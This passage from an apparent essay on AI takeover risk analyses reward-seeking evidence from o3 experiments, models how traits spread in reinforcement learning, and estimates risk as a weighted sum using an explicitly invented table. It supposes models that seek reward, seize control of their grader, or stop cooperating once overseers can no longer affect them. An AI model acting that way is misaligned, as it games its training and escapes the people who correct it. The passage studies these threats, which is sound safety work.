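The o3 results are the best evidence for the fallback, because a wish to please the grader could apply to almost any task, but they fall well short of showing a single lasting objective. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of situation, and they tested only coding and related tasks. They also can't determine with their method whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The difference matters for power-seeking because a model that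 seeks a high score on its present task has little use for lasting control, unless controlling the grader is the easiest way to get the score. A model that seeks approval to protect a long-term goal could stop cooperating as soon as its graders lost the ability to affect it.

### Which traits spread in training

Whether reward-seeking becomes common depends on how it competes with other habits. A habit of checking one particular file might earn reward in a few training tasks, while working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly all of them. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is worrying because varied training is also a standard way to prevent a system from learning the wrong lesson. A model's habits before reinforcement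 learning matter too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a process in which training amplifies tendencies that were already common.

A short equation shows when a trait will spread. Give each possible response a trait score s, such as 1 if the model reasons about its grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a step of training multiplies the probability of that response. If the scores don't change, then:

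change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The right-hand side is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to favour responses that have the trait. Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and a step of training raises their share from 50 to 60 percent. If all the good responses and none of the bad ones have the trait, the trait also rises from 50 to 60 percent. If half of the good responses and half of the bad ones have it, the covariance is zero and the trait stays at 50 percent, even though the model's work improves by the same amount.

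*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this equation in a small simulation. Reward rises the same way in every version, but the trait changes in different ways. Developers therefore can't tell from a rising score whether they are also training a model to seek reward or power, so they have to measure the trait itself.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The authors hope that such measurements will help settle a debate that now consists mostly of qualitative arguments. This kind of work could measure Grace's unknown force. It would not by itself show how strong a trait must be to cause a catastrophe, because a trait can become common without being that strong.

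### Risk as a weighted sum

If danger depends on the kind of system people build, the overall risk is an average over the possible kinds, weighted by how likely each is:

overall risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each w is the probability that the first system capable of taking control from humanity is of a certain kind, and the matching r is the probability that a system of that kind would cause a catastrophe. All the numbers in the following table are invented to show how the sum works.

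| Kind of system | Risk if people build it | Weight without strong pressure | Weight with strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a maximizer of results | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Seeks reward in most situations | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Has drives or characters that depend on the situation | 4% | 50% | 35% |
| Reliably accepts limits and shutdown | 1% | 30% | 15% |
| Overall risk | | 7.8% | 17.6% |

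Without strong pressure, the overall risk is 2.5 + 3 + 2 + 0.3 = 7.8 percent. Systems close to maximizers account for almost a third of that, although they have only a 5 percent weight. So showing that most AI systems won't be maximizers is not enough to show that the risk is small. With strong pressure, the overall risk more than doubles, even though the risk from each kind of system stays the same.

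The robustness claim requires the risk to be high in every row. The fallback only requires enough of the weight to fall on high-risk rows, so evidence about training can support the fallback without settling what "goal" means. The risk estimates for each row also need evidence. If systems with drives that depend on the situation had a 10 percent risk instead of 4 percent, the total risk without strong pressure would rise from 7.8 to 10.8 percent.

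The sum is too simple if many developers build powerful systems at about the same time. Suppose, again for illustration, that they build 200 systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being a dangerous maximizer. The chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. Whether a dangerous system could take control would depend on whether people and the other systems could stop it.

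### Verdict for systems without a single objective

- Goal Realization holds only in part. Power would help with many of the results that a system's separate drives favour, but there may be no overall goal for it to help with. A system that follows fixed rules benefits from extra resources only if its rules make use of them.
- Goal Pursuit fails for weak pseudo-agents, which can tend toward a result without looking for new means to it. It can hold in some situations for systems with learned drives or characters, and it becomes more likely if training gives them an objective that applies across many tasks. The experiments on o3 suggest that training can push in this direction, but the failure to find the same effect in Olmo 3 suggests that it doesn't always do so.
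- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow. It would need training or competition to produce a lasting objective that conflicts with human control, in a system that gives too little weight to what people would lose. The pressures toward more coherent and autonomous systems make this more likely, but nobody has measured how strong they are or how much would be enough.
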